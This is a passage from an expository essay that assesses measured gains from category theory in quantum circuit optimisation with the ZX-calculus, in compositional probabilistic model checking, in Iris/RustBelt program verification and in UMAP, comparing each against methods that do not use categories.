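5. Discard the diagram and return to the original circuit. Change the table so that the first phase is π/4 + π/4 = π/2 and the second is 0.

A phase of π/2 is an S gate and a phase of 0 is no gate, so the T-count falls from two to zero. The last step is valid because the simplification used only the sum of α₁ and α₂. The circuits with phases π/4 and π/4 and with phases π/2 and 0 therefore reduce to the same diagram, so they perform the same operation.

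Larger circuits need more rewriting before any phases can combine. The procedure deletes spiders whose phases are multiples of π/2 and rewires their neighbours, using two operations from graph theory, local complementation and pivoting. When a phase that is not a multiple of π/2 blocks a deletion, the procedure moves it onto a "phase gadget", a one-legged spider attached to a hub that connects to several other spiders. In a circuit without H gates, a gadget with phase α applies a factor of e^(iα) to the parts of the state in which an odd number of the connected qubits are 1. Two gadgets with the same connections merge, however far apart their phases were in the original circuit. If the phases have opposite signs, one subtracts from the other, so two T gates can cancel without leaving an S gate.

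Earlier optimisers tracked the same odd-or-even conditions as phase polynomials. But H gates destroy this structure, so those optimisers had to cut the circuit into sections without H gates or use extra qubits to work around those gates.

### The 2019 benchmark

Kissinger and van de Wetering put the method into PyZX, an open-source Python library, and ran it on 36 circuits for tasks such as addition and multiplication. They compared its T-counts with the best known for circuits without extra qubits. By their count PyZX matched or beat the record on 26 circuits, and it beat the record on six. They also passed its output to TODD, an optimiser that treats the problem as one of factoring a three-dimensional array of numbers. The combination beat the record on 20 circuits and never did worse than it. Two of the circuits show where the diagrams helped and where they didn't:

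| Circuit | T gates at start | Best earlier result | PyZX | PyZX and TODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod5_4 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| gf(2^8)-mult | 448 | 216 | 264 | 214 |

The first circuit contains H gates that hampered earlier methods. The second multiplies two numbers in a finite field, an operation used in cryptography. After simple preparation, it has almost no H gates, so phase polynomials suit it well.

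This is a good benchmark because the circuits came from earlier papers by other groups, anyone can recount the gates, and most runs took a few seconds on an ordinary laptop. But the headline result is slightly overstated. The set left out some of the larger finite-field multipliers, and PyZX alone did worse than the published record on every multiplier that remained. The figure of 26 also seems to include the circuit qcla-mod7, for which PyZX left 237 T gates and the published record was 235.

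That record was wrong. PyZX can compare two circuits by joining one to the reverse of the other and simplifying the result. If only plain wires remain, the circuits are equal, and the list of rewrites is a proof. All 36 optimised circuits passed this check. Kissinger and van de Wetering then ran it on a rival group's published circuits, and all of them passed except qcla-mod7.

A failure of this kind doesn't by itself prove that a circuit is faulty, because the simplifier may just have got stuck. It took another program, Matthew Amy's Feynman, to show that the published circuit was faulty. ZX rewriting was still useful, because it had confirmed the good circuits and singled out the one that needed checking.

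### The same counts without ZX

A few days after the preprint appeared, Fang Zhang and Jianxin Chen of Alibaba released almost the same numbers. *Optimizing T gates in Clifford+T circuit as π/4 rotations around Paulis* (Zhang and Chen, 2019) describes their method, which uses matrix algebra that had been standard in quantum computing for years. The Pauli operators X, Y and Z are three basic operations on a qubit, and a T gate is a rotation by π/4 around Z. Moving a Clifford gate past such a rotation changes its axis, possibly to a combination of Pauli operators on several qubits, but not its angle. One can therefore move all the Clifford gates to the end of the circuit, leaving a list of π/4 rotations, one for each T gate.

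Two neighbouring rotations around the same axis combine into a rotation by π/2, which is a Clifford gate. If there are other rotations between them, the two can still combine as long as one of them commutes with all the rotations in between, which is easy to check. In the example above, the gates H, CNOT and H together form a controlled-Z gate, which leaves the Z axis unchanged, so both T gates are rotations around the same axis and merge.

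Zhang and Chen also explain the most impressive result in the table, for the mod5_4 circuit. This circuit contains several controlled-Z gates written as H, CNOT, H. First rewriting each of these with CNOT and S gates is a small change to the input, and it lets an older phase-polynomial program called Tpar get the circuit down to 8 T gates as well. Phase teleportation leaves the number of CNOTs unchanged, and the rotation method doesn't increase it either.

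Category theory deserves very little credit for the 2019 T-counts, because their independent discovery within days is about the clearest evidence one could get that they would have been found without it.

Kissinger and van de Wetering didn't know why two such different methods gave the same answers. Van de Wetering, Yeung and colleagues (2024) explained much of this in *Optimal compilation of parametrised quantum circuits*. They studied circuits of Clifford gates and phase gates in which each phase is an unknown that appears only once. They proved that the 2019 ZX method reduces the number of unknown phases as far as possible, provided that the new phases depend on the old ones in a sufficiently well-behaved way, including that each old phase contributes to only one new phase. Under these conditions, the only useful step is to merge phases by adding or subtracting them. They thought it likely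 that the rotation method reaches the same optimum, but didn't prove it.

Both 2019 methods treat a T gate as a phase of unknown size, so neither can go below this floor. Later data fit the explanation well. Vandaele (2024), in *Lower T-count with faster algorithms*, prepared circuits with a newer program for merging rotations. The program's T-counts equal PyZX's on all 29 circuits that also appear in the 2019 benchmark.

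An optimiser can go below the floor only by using the fact that the phases are π/4, as TODD does. No efficient method is likely to find the minimum in general. Van de Wetering and colleagues showed that a circuit with both T gates and unknown phases can encode a logical formula so that two phases merge only if the formula is always true or never true. Minimising the number of phases is then at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, a standard hard problem.

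The optimality theorem is a new result about compilation, and its proof uses the ZX-calculus throughout. It is less certain that the proof needed the calculus, because *Optimal number of parametrized rotations and Hadamard gates in parametrized Clifford circuits* (2024) covers the same class of circuits in terms of rotations.

### Getting a circuit back out

Phase teleportation simplifies a ZX-diagram and then discards it, because the simplified diagram usually no longer looks like a circuit. In a circuit, each qubit has one wire running from left to right, and every gate is reversible. Spiders in a ZX-diagram can have any number of legs, and the rewrite rules don't depend on the order of events. A compiler would therefore have to extract a circuit from the simplified diagram before a machine could run it.

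Niel de Beaudrap, Kissinger and van de Wetering proved in 2022 that circuit extraction is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. It becomes tractable when the diagram has a property called flow, which is roughly an ordering of the spiders in which later operations can correct for the random outcomes of earlier measurements. Fischbach and colleagues list several versions of flow, each of which makes extraction possible in polynomial time.

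A tractable extraction can still give a poor circuit. In 2019 the circuits that PyZX extracted often had more gates than the originals. *Effective Compression of Quantum Braided Circuits Aided by ZX-Calculus*, a 2019 paper on an older way of computing with the surface code, used PyZX for a first round of reduction. It noted that the output tended to contain many H gates, which the paper's cost measure penalised.

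The bottleneck also limits the T-count. Kissinger and van de Wetering found that applying phase-polynomial methods directly to a diagram could make its T-count very low but typically destroyed the flow. The resulting circuit would work only if certain measurements gave the right outcomes, which nobody can guarantee. Phase teleportation avoids this problem but leaves every CNOT and H gate where it was.

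### Newer records

Programs that don't use ZX-diagrams have since taken most of the records. Vandaele's FastTODD, a quicker version of TODD, reduces the worst-case running time for a circuit with n qubits and m T gates from the order of n³m⁵ steps to n⁴m³. The difference is large when the compiler may add a qubit for each awkward H gate. On an 8-bit adder with 173 T gates after merging, TODD took an hour and a half to reduce the count to 128, while FastTODD reached 119 in about a second.

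Without extra qubits, the 2019 combination of PyZX and TODD left fewer T gates than FastTODD on nine of the circuits both were tested on, although Vandaele describes FastTODD's counts as the best known. On the circuit mod-mult-55, PyZX and TODD left 20 T gates and FastTODD left 28.

Ruiz and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used machine learning instead. Their system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, encodes a circuit's T gates in a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones. It then plays a game in which each move removes one simple component from the array. Each component corresponds to one T gate, so the shortest game gives the circuit with the fewest T gates. Van de Wetering helped build the system.

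AlphaTensor-Quantum did best on the finite-field multipliers, where ZX had been weakest. For gf(2^8)-mult, PyZX alone left 264 T gates, PyZX with TODD left 214, FastTODD left 205, and AlphaTensor-Quantum left 123. It found a multiplication method whose step count grows more slowly with the size of the numbers, similar to Anatoly Karatsuba's 1960 method for ordinary computers. Merging phases could not have produced this method, because it doesn't change the underlying algorithm. Vandaele then gave an explicit construction with the same growth rate, which FastTODD reduced to 135 T gates.

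The system takes a lot of computation to run. In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) tried to reproduce its results on three small circuits, using the part of the code that DeepMind had released. They matched all three T-counts for the basic version. For the version that exploits special constructions with spare qubits, they matched one. The other two came out at 12 instead of 4, and fell to 8 and 10 after more computation.

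They also trained a general version on random circuits of five to eight qubits to avoid retraining for each new circuit. It beat PyZX and TODD on average for five and six qubits but lost to them at eight. PyZX and TODD were several orders of magnitude faster than the original system, taking about 0.06 seconds for a 15-qubit circuit. Zen and colleagues still used PyZX to reduce each circuit before running AlphaTensor-Quantum, as in the original method.

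### PyZX in other people's projects

That makes PyZX a working tool. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* (Gratsea and Otten, 2025) also uses it, as one of three main software packages. The paper estimates the resources a quantum computer would need to calculate the energy of a ruthenium catalyst that helps turn carbon dioxide into methanol. On a test circuit with 129 logical qubits, PyZX cut the T-count by 20 per cent, from 83.5 million to 66.7 million. The number of two-qubit gates in each repeated block fell much further, from 10,880 to 363.

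Gratsea and Otten's larger claims need more caution. They report that PyZX cut the T-count of the main circuit by a factor of 8.6, but their counts, about 900 million before and 160 million after, imply a factor of 5.6. In one comparison, turning on the ZX step reduced the estimated running time from 82 years to eight months. However, the main circuits were stand-ins of roughly the right size, and PyZX skipped some of their operations. Gratsea and Otten say further work is needed to separate the effect of ZX from that of the next compilation stage, and they didn't try a rival optimiser in place of PyZX.

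A more systematic test also found a saving of about a fifth. De Silva, Mahasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Evaluation of ZX-Calculus Optimization for Solovay–Kitaev Quantum Circuit Synthesis*, generated 1,200 single-qubit circuits with a general-purpose method and optimised them with PyZX. Average T-counts fell by 18.5 to 22.2 per cent, and the percentage hardly changed as the circuits grew 25 times longer. But the circuits were wasteful to begin with. De Silva and colleagues point out that more specialised methods for the same job produce sequences 10 to 100 times shorter. They too left a comparison with other optimisers for later.

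### Designing error correction

The ZX-calculus may have a stronger claim to practical value in quantum error correction than in circuit compilation. In the surface code, each logical qubit occupies a patch of physical qubits, and lattice surgery computes by merging and splitting patches. De Beaudrap and Dominic Horsman showed in 2017 that these operations behave like spiders. Splitting a patch corresponds to a spider with one leg in and two out, and merging two patches corresponds to a spider with two legs in and one out. The two types of patch boundary give the Z-spiders and X-spiders.

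This eases the extraction problem because a lattice-surgery compiler can lay out the spiders of a simplified diagram directly as patches in space and time, without turning the diagram back into a sequence of gates. The compiler must still handle random measurement outcomes, so it needs some form of flow.

Several tools take this approach. The open-source project tqec relates ZX-diagrams to three-dimensional layouts of blocks and pipes, from which it generates surface-code circuits. TopoLS, a research compiler, combines ZX rewriting with a search for compact layouts. *Qubit-count optimization using ZX-calculus* uses the rules to turn saving qubits into known problems in graph theory. This 2024 method cut the number of qubits by up to 65 per cent in circuits whose T-counts other programs had already reduced.

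In 2023, researchers at PsiQuantum, a company trying to build a quantum computer from light, used ZX-diagrams to relate different ways of running a surface code. Some apply gates to qubits that stay in place, while PsiQuantum's own approach repeatedly measures small groups of photons. Each approach had its own notation and literature. The researchers drew them all as ZX-diagrams and showed that local rewrites turn one into another, so a designer can transfer improvements between approaches.

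Daniel Litinski's 2019 scheme for lattice surgery, which has been widely used since, compiles programs with Pauli rotations, much like Zhang and Chen's, and needs no ZX-diagrams. Litinski knew that notation as well as anybody, yet he and four co-authors chose ZX to compare error-correction schemes in the PsiQuantum paper. This is modest evidence that ZX is better for that purpose.

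## Measured gains in verification

PyZX's check that two quantum circuits are equal is a small example of verification, which means proving that a design does what it should. Researchers have applied category theory to two larger verification problems: calculating how likely a system is to fail, and proving that programs handle memory safely.

### Markov decision processes and state explosion

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that involves choice and chance. It has a set of states, some actions to choose from in each state, and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For example, a delivery robot at a junction might choose between a short corridor, where it meets an obstacle one time in five, and a longer corridor that is always clear. States can also have rewards, which represent any quantity that accumulates, such as the number of parcels delivered.

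A scheduler is a rule that picks an action in every state. A probabilistic model checker looks for the best scheduler and computes its value, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal or the highest expected reward. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly recalculates it from the values of the possible next states.

Value iteration normally keeps the whole model in memory, and models grow fast as variables are added. If the robot can be in 1,000 places with 100 battery levels, in a building with ten doors that may each be open or shut, the model has 1,000 × 100 × 2¹⁰ states, or about 100 million. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

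### Why reward alone does not compose

Many large models consist of repeated smaller ones. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as string diagrams. Each box is an MDP with entrances, where a run comes in, and exits, where it leaves. Sequential composition joins the exits of one part to the entrances of the next. The other operation, ⊕, puts two parts side by side, and a run passes through only one of them at a time. Wires can go in both directions, so a run can leave a part and return to it later.

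To solve the model part by part, one must decide what to record about each part. The goal is an expected reward, so the obvious choice is to record only that, but it isn't enough. Suppose a run gets through part A with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets stuck. The runs that get through collect 4 on average, and weighting this by the probability gives A a reward of 2. Part B has an exit probability of 0.8 and a weighted reward of 4. When B follows A, the reward from A counts only if the run also gets through B, and the reward from B counts only if the run has got through A:

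2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.6

Runs that get through both parts collect 4 + 5 = 9 on average and occur with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which again gives 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.

If we replace A with a part that has the same weighted reward, 2, but an exit probability of 0.25, the total becomes 2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.6. The two versions of A have equal rewards but give different totals, so any formula for the total must include the probability of reaching each exit as well as the rewards.

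When parts have several entrances and exits, each part has a table of such pairs, and the software composes two parts by multiplying their tables as matrices. When a part loops, the software also solves a linear equation. For example, if a part exits with probability 0.4 and sends the run back to its own entrance with probability 0.5, the equation gives the probability that the run eventually exits, which is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5² × 0.4 + … = 0.8.

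The open MDPs are the arrows of one category, the tables are the arrows of another, and the solution is a functor between them, much like the black box functor for circuits. The second category needs enough structure to interpret sequences, sums and loops. Rewards alone don't provide this structure, so the category also records exit probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues worked this out first for models with one-way wires and no choices, then used general constructions from category theory to add choices and two-way wires. For models with choices, sequential composition followed directly from the general theory, but they had to define sums and loops by analogy.

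### The CompMDP experiments

Their program, CompMDP, is a prototype in Python. For each part of a model, it keeps a table for every scheduler except those that another scheduler matches or beats on every entry. The team tested it on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, using three families of models they designed. Patrol has layers of tasks, rooms, floors and buildings. Wholesale has a similar layout with more loops and choices, and Packets represents fifty batches of 100 packets sent over an unreliable link. On eight Patrol and Wholesale models with roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ states, CompMDP took between 6 and 130 seconds.

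Much of this speed comes from solving a repeated part once and reusing the result. To measure the effect, the team gave identical parts different names, so that the program treated them as different. Doubling the number of names raised the time for one Patrol model from 21 to 42 seconds, and adding more raised it to 83 seconds. The test is properly controlled, but it measures the effect of reuse, and any program that stores its results for repeated parts should show much the same pattern.

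They also compared CompMDP with PRISM, an established model checker that solves the whole model at once. A "freeze" option lets the user choose how far down to divide a model, and CompMDP sends any frozen part to PRISM.

| Model | States | Fully divided | Partly divided | PRISM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets1 | 250,000 | over 1,200 s | 1 s | 65 s |
| Patrol5 | 10⁸ | 22 s | 22 s | over 1,200 s |
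| Wholesale5 | 5 × 10⁷ | over 1,200 s | 14 s | over 1,200 s |

Full division timed out on all four Packets models because the lower layer is large and has no clear structure to exploit. PRISM solved each of them in about a minute. The team recommends freezing about half of the layers. The comparison covers only six models, since the other Patrol and Wholesale models became too large when translated into PRISM's input format.

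A poster by the same team, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues' *Compositional Model Checking via Monoidal Categories*, mentions a 6,000-fold speed-up and adds that including more duplicates can make the advantage arbitrarily large. The figure therefore reflects how repetitive the model was as much as how good the algorithm is.

A fairer measure of the gain is what CompMDP can do that earlier methods could not. In 2022 Sebastian Junges and Matthijs Spaan published a method for analyzing models with repeated parts without category theory. In practice it required each part to have a single exit, which rules out Patrol and Wholesale. CompMDP removed this restriction, but unlike the older method, it cannot exploit similarities between parts that have different probabilities.

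CompMDP also does not address the most familiar kind of state explosion, which comes from parts that change at the same time, like the robot's battery and the ten doors. String diagrams of MDPs describe stages that a run passes through one after another. Watanabe and colleagues believe that handling parts that run in parallel would require far more information about each part than its exit probabilities.

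### Pareto curves without category theory

CompMDP's main weakness is the number of schedulers it may have to examine. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt, Junges and two others, 2024) presents a solution, tested on models that each had more than 10³² schedulers.

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors. One scheduler gets it to the left door with probability 0.7 and the right door with probability 0.1, and another does so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. If the robot's chance of finishing its job is 0.9 from the left door and 0.2 from the right, the first scheduler is better, at 0.65 against 0.39. If those two chances are swapped, the second is better, at 0.60 against 0.23. Someone who looks only at this room therefore can't discard either scheduler. The best trade-offs, including random mixtures of schedulers, form a Pareto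 curve.

The new program uses existing algorithms for problems with several goals to approximate each part's curve from below and above. It then replaces each part with a tiny model that has one action for each corner of the approximate curve, joins these models, and solves the result. It computes the probability of reaching an exit and doesn't yet handle rewards.

The paper keeps the string diagrams as a notation with two operations, but the team points out that it presents all its definitions, results and proofs "without any use of category theory". This is close to a test of whether the tool still runs without category theory, and it does. But the test isn't controlled, because the algorithm also changed and Watanabe already knew from CompMDP which information to carry.

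The team built the program on top of Storm, another established model checker, and compared it with solving the whole model in Storm. They had 50 test models, a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | States | Whole model | Coarse curves | Fine curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way grid, 250 × 250 large rooms | 6.6 × 10⁸ | out of memory | 58 s | 141 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 258 s | 11 s | 22 s |
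| Chain of 10 dice games | 9.9 × 10⁴ | 4 s | 2 s | 145 s |
| Two-way grid, 100 × 100 small rooms | 8.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | out of time | out of time |

The first row is a verification gain, since the older method could not solve the model on the same machine. In the last row, the program failed on every two-way grid, including some that Storm solved in 19 to 145 seconds. A room in a two-way grid can have four exits, so its curve becomes a surface in four dimensions, and the program handles more than three dimensions poorly.

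Coarse curves can also give useless answers. On a 250 × 250 grid of dice games, the lower and upper bounds were so far apart that they gave no information about the probability. Fine curves brought the error below 0.001 and took 88 seconds. As a stand-in for CompMDP, which the team didn't run, they had their own program compute the curves exactly, and it ran out of time or memory on these models.

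Later that year, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, used information about the rest of the diagram. In the room example, a program given the chances of success beyond the two doors can choose a scheduler directly, without the whole curve. One version solved a one-way grid with 21 million states in 100 seconds, where both ordinary value iteration and the earlier curve method failed. It also solved the two-way grid in the last row of the table, but in 32 seconds, compared with 15 for the ordinary method on the same machine. Storing partial curves for reuse, the idea in the paper's title, usually slowed the program down. The algorithms are not guaranteed to terminate, and the models were again synthetic ones from the team's own collection.

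### Work since 2025

Later work in this line addresses other questions about MDPs. In *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) ask whether a scheduler can visit certain marked states infinitely often with probability one, as a robot must to keep returning to its charger. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient to record, for each strategy that avoids getting stuck inside a part, the set of exits it may reach and whether it may pass through a marked state. The exact probabilities don't matter. They give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time but report no experiments. Watanabe (2025) extended the Pareto approach to parity games, a type of infinite two-player game that verification researchers use to represent complicated requirements.

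The most recent gain came without string diagrams. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) presents a method that uses the requirement to simplify the model. If the requirement is that every request eventually gets a reply, a request followed at once by a reply has the same effect as a reply alone. The program can then replace the two steps with one and multiply their probabilities. In the paper's small example, this reduces six states to four. The method was up to 18 times as fast as Storm on public benchmarks, which provide better evidence than models designed by the team. However, it applies only to Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices.

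### Could someone have found the pair without categories?

The team's poster says that computer scientists have used category theory mostly as a theoretical aid and that "concrete algorithmic benefits have been rare". It presents CompMDP as an exception, because the team learned what information to carry from part to part by searching for a suitable category.

That account is believable, but there were easier ways to find the same pair. The rule 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 4 has the form of the product rule for derivatives. If every successful run through A collects exactly 4, A can be written as 0.5z⁴ and B, in the same way, as 0.8z⁵. At z = 1, each expression equals the exit probability and its derivative equals the weighted reward. The product is 0.4z⁹, whose derivative at 1 is 3.6. Probability students learn this technique as generating functions.

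Computational linguists had already used the same pairs. Around 2001, Jason Eisner introduced the "expectation semiring" to train models of language. It multiplies pairs of a probability and a weighted value by exactly this rule, and it also handles loops. It had no schedulers to choose between, so it would not have provided all of CompMDP. Watanabe and colleagues thought their equations for rewards were probably new, but Eisner had already used the central one.

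The team therefore used category theory as a guide to tell when their list of information was complete, which is helpful when the answer is less familiar than a product rule. The software's speed came from reusing results, approximating curves, and using Storm and PRISM, not from category theory.

### Iris and RustBelt

The program logic Iris, a set of rules for proving facts about programs, uses a categorical construction. Lars Birkedal, Derek Dreyer, Ralf Jung and others introduced Iris in 2015 for programs whose threads share memory. It runs inside Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, which checks every step of a proof.

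Proofs in Iris rely on invariants, which are assertions about shared memory that hold at every moment. The difficulty is in saying what an assertion is. An assertion describes the current resources, which include a table of the invariants in force, and those invariants are themselves assertions. In simplified form, the collection P of all assertions must satisfy

P ≅ (names → P) → {true, false}

No ordinary set does, because the right-hand side contains every yes-or-no property of tables of assertions. Georg Cantor showed that there are always more such properties of a set's members than there are members.

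Iris avoids this problem by counting steps of computation. An assertion may hold for the next n steps without holding forever, and an assertion stored in the table takes effect one step later. P up to step n then depends only on P up to step n − 1, so one can build the solution step by step. The right-hand side is treated as a functor, and a solution is an object that the functor leaves essentially unchanged. Pierre America and Jan Rutten proved a version of the theorem that guarantees a solution in 1989, for metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance. Iris's Rocq code includes the construction, and users see it only as a "later" symbol in their proofs.

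RustBelt, which Jung, Dreyer and two colleagues published in 2018, shows what this makes possible. The programming language Rust prevents many memory errors by rejecting programs that break its rules, but its standard library includes blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of these rules. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains that RustBelt models a language close to one of the Rust compiler's internal forms and interprets each type as a statement in Iris. RustBelt accounts for unsafe code, unlike two other well-known formal models of Rust.

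The proof has three parts. The first shows that Rust's typing rules are correct under this interpretation, and the second shows that any program that satisfies the interpretation is safe to run. The third deals with each unsafe library separately, showing that its code behaves as its declared types require. Safe programs that use the library then need no further proof. The work also exposed a mistake in the standard library, which had allowed threads to share a lock-related object when this wasn't safe.

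The gain here is a stronger guarantee, although it applies to a simplified model of Rust. Other groups build on Iris, so it counts as a working tool. *Corten* (Farka, Abate and colleagues, 2026) uses Iris in a system that stays closer to Rust as programmers write it. On synthetic tests, Corten's program logic and automation made proofs two to four times smaller than direct proofs from the definition of the language. This measures the benefit of the layers Corten adds, not of the recursive equation underneath them.

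Iris uses the categorical theorem, but a logic of this kind could have been built on foundations with less category theory. Andrew Appel and David McAllester introduced the idea of counting steps in 2001, in elementary terms. In 2010, Appel, Aquinas Hobor and Robert Dockins published a general method for solving equations like the one above, using little category theory beyond the notion of a functor. Appel's Verified Software Toolchain, a rival to Iris, used this method to verify C programs.

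### seL4, CompCert and HACMS

The best-known verified systems did not depend on such theorems. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, matches its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, while the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. The team proved that the code refines a detailed design and that the design refines an abstract specification, using a method that computer scientists had developed since the 1970s. Category theory contributed only indirectly. The team wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell and used monads to organise the specifications, mainly as a convenient notation for programs that change stored data.

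CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. Xavier Leroy, who had earlier replaced Caml's categorical machine, created it. CompCert works in a series of passes. Leroy proved each pass correct separately, and these proofs combine into a proof for the whole series. This makes CompCert compositional in just the way that advocates of category theory recommend, but the argument needs only elementary logic.

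There is also unusually good evidence comparing CompCert with other compilers. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported on testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested, including commercial ones, produced wrong code for some of these programs. They found such errors in CompCert's unverified parts, but none in its verified parts after six years of processor time. None of the work on MDPs or Rust has had as demanding an outside test.

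The American defence research agency DARPA tried to apply such methods to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. In one trial, professional attackers spent six weeks trying to take over an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They started with access to one part of its onboard computer, but seL4 kept them from getting further. Engineers at the contractor Galois wrote some of the programme's flight software in special-purpose languages built on Haskell, so monads played a supporting part here too.

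These projects show that engineers can obtain very strong guarantees without category theory, if they are willing to spend years on the proofs. They don't prove that category theory would have been useless to them, because nobody has verified the same kernel both with and without it. But nothing in the record of CompMDP or Iris suggests that it would have saved many of seL4's 20 person-years.

HACMS engineers also wrote a contract for each component, stating what it may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, and used software to check that the contracts were compatible. Watanabe and colleagues discuss a similar method for probabilistic systems that run in parallel. They call it practical because experts in a field often know which contracts to write, but note that software can't always find the contracts automatically. CompMDP doesn't need an expert to write contracts,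 but it only handles stages that run in sequence. Parallel components are more common in engineering, and category theory hasn't yet provided a substitute for expert judgement in writing their contracts.

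## Tests in machine learning and language processing

People judge a machine learning method mainly by running it, rather than by a proof as in verification, so it is fairly easy to run a controlled test of a categorical theory of such a method. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with UMAP, a program for plotting complicated data. When they reversed the order of the numbers that its theory supplies, the picture was at least as good.

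### The theory and the program behind UMAP

Biologists who measure thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells can't plot the data directly, because each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) turns such data into a flat map on which similar cells lie close together. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) presented the program along with a derivation from category theory. Google Scholar listed 19,058 citations of the paper by August 2025, according to *The Theory behind UMAP?* (Wegmann, 2026).

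The derivation assumes that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface inside the high-dimensional space. Real data form clumps, so McInnes and colleagues rescale distances around each point according to how far away its nearest neighbours are, which makes every neighbourhood look equally crowded. The drawback is that the distance from A to B may then differ from the distance from B to A, because each point has its own scale.

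Category theory provides a way to merge these conflicting measurements. A simplicial set is a shape made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and it can be defined as a functor that lists the pieces and how they fit together. In a fuzzy simplicial set, each piece also has a strength between 0 and 1. The mathematician David Spivak had sketched a pair of functors that translate between fuzzy simplicial sets and spaces with distances, and McInnes and colleagues adapted them to finite data. A distance d becomes an edge of strength e^(−d), which makes merging easy. If the edge between A and B has strength 0.8 by A's ruler and 0.5 by B's, their fuzzy union is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The best map is the one whose fuzzy simplicial set most closely matches that of the data.

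The program ignores triangles and everything above them. In outline, it runs these steps:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each point (15 by default).
2. Give the edge to the nearest neighbour a strength of 1. Let the other strengths fall off exponentially with distance, at a rate that makes all k of them add up to log₂ k.
3. Merge the two strengths of each edge with the formula above.
4. Place the points on the map with spectral embedding, a standard method for drawing graphs.
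5. Repeatedly pick edges at random, favouring strong ones, and pull their ends together. After each pull, push one end away from a few random points (five by default).

The random pushes in the last step are an example of negative sampling, which greatly reduces computation. A program that followed the theory exactly would have to consider every pair of points, and a million points form about 500 billion pairs.

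### What UMAP really optimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of the pulls and pushes. They found that negative sampling saves time but also almost eliminates the repulsion between points. For a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the published formula gives pairs an average repulsion weight of 0.9999, while the largest effective weight in the program is 0.0043.

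This changes the map the program looks for. If an edge has strength μ and its ends repel with weight r, the ideal similarity between them on the map is μ/(μ + r). With r at 0.0043, an edge of strength 0.9 should have a similarity of 0.995, and an edge of strength 0.1 should have 0.96. The program therefore treats weak and strong edges almost alike, and keeps little of the information in the derived strengths beyond which points are neighbours.

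To check this, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the edge strengths in the worm data, so that each cell had the strongest edge to the most distant of its neighbours. The map looked much the same, and they thought it slightly better because it was more compact. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no dimension reduction, and started it from the correct answer. UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a thin circle, and the missing repulsion explains this artefact.

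Following the theory more closely makes the results worse. Damrich and Hamprecht cite an experiment by Böhm, Berens and Kobak, who optimised a close approximation of the published formula without negative sampling. The points spread so far apart that the map was unusable. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that UMAP works because the sampling balances total attraction and total repulsion. Negative sampling does not come from the theory of fuzzy simplicial sets. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2023) traces it to a 2013 paper on word vectors and notes that LargeVis, an earlier program for drawing data, also used it.

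Biologists had also credited UMAP with showing the large-scale structure of data better than t-SNE, the leading method before it. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman showed that this belief rested on an unfair comparison, in which t-SNE started from random positions and UMAP started from a rough layout computed from the data, called a spectral embedding. In their own tests, the two methods did equally badly from a random start and equally well from an informative one.

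The theory also contained mistakes. Many came from an unpublished draft by Spivak, who had warned readers that it might contain errors. Wegmann found a scaling factor whose formula can divide by zero and a map that was supposed to shrink distances but can stretch them. Wegmann repaired the definitions and confirmed that the strengths of each point's own edges follow from the corrected theory, but added that this doesn't establish whether the theory explains UMAP's performance. Users hadn't noticed the mistakes because the code never depended on the faulty definitions.

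McInnes and colleagues also compared an edge's strength to the probability that the edge exists, but gave no argument for the comparison. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) offers a possible basis for it by showing that every finite fuzzy simplicial set arises from a probability distribution over ordinary simplicial sets. The paper uses this result to build a variant of UMAP that behaves much like the original.

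UMAP is a good working tool, and the theory may well have helped McInnes and colleagues design it. But the experiments contradict the theory's main testable claim, that the map succeeds by reproducing the merged strengths.

### Grammar as a functor

Category theory made one small successful prediction in language processing. Around 2010, programs commonly represented a word as a vector, a list of numbers summarising which other words appear near it. This worked well for single words, but researchers had no agreed way to combine word vectors to represent sentences. Simply adding the vectors gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same meaning.

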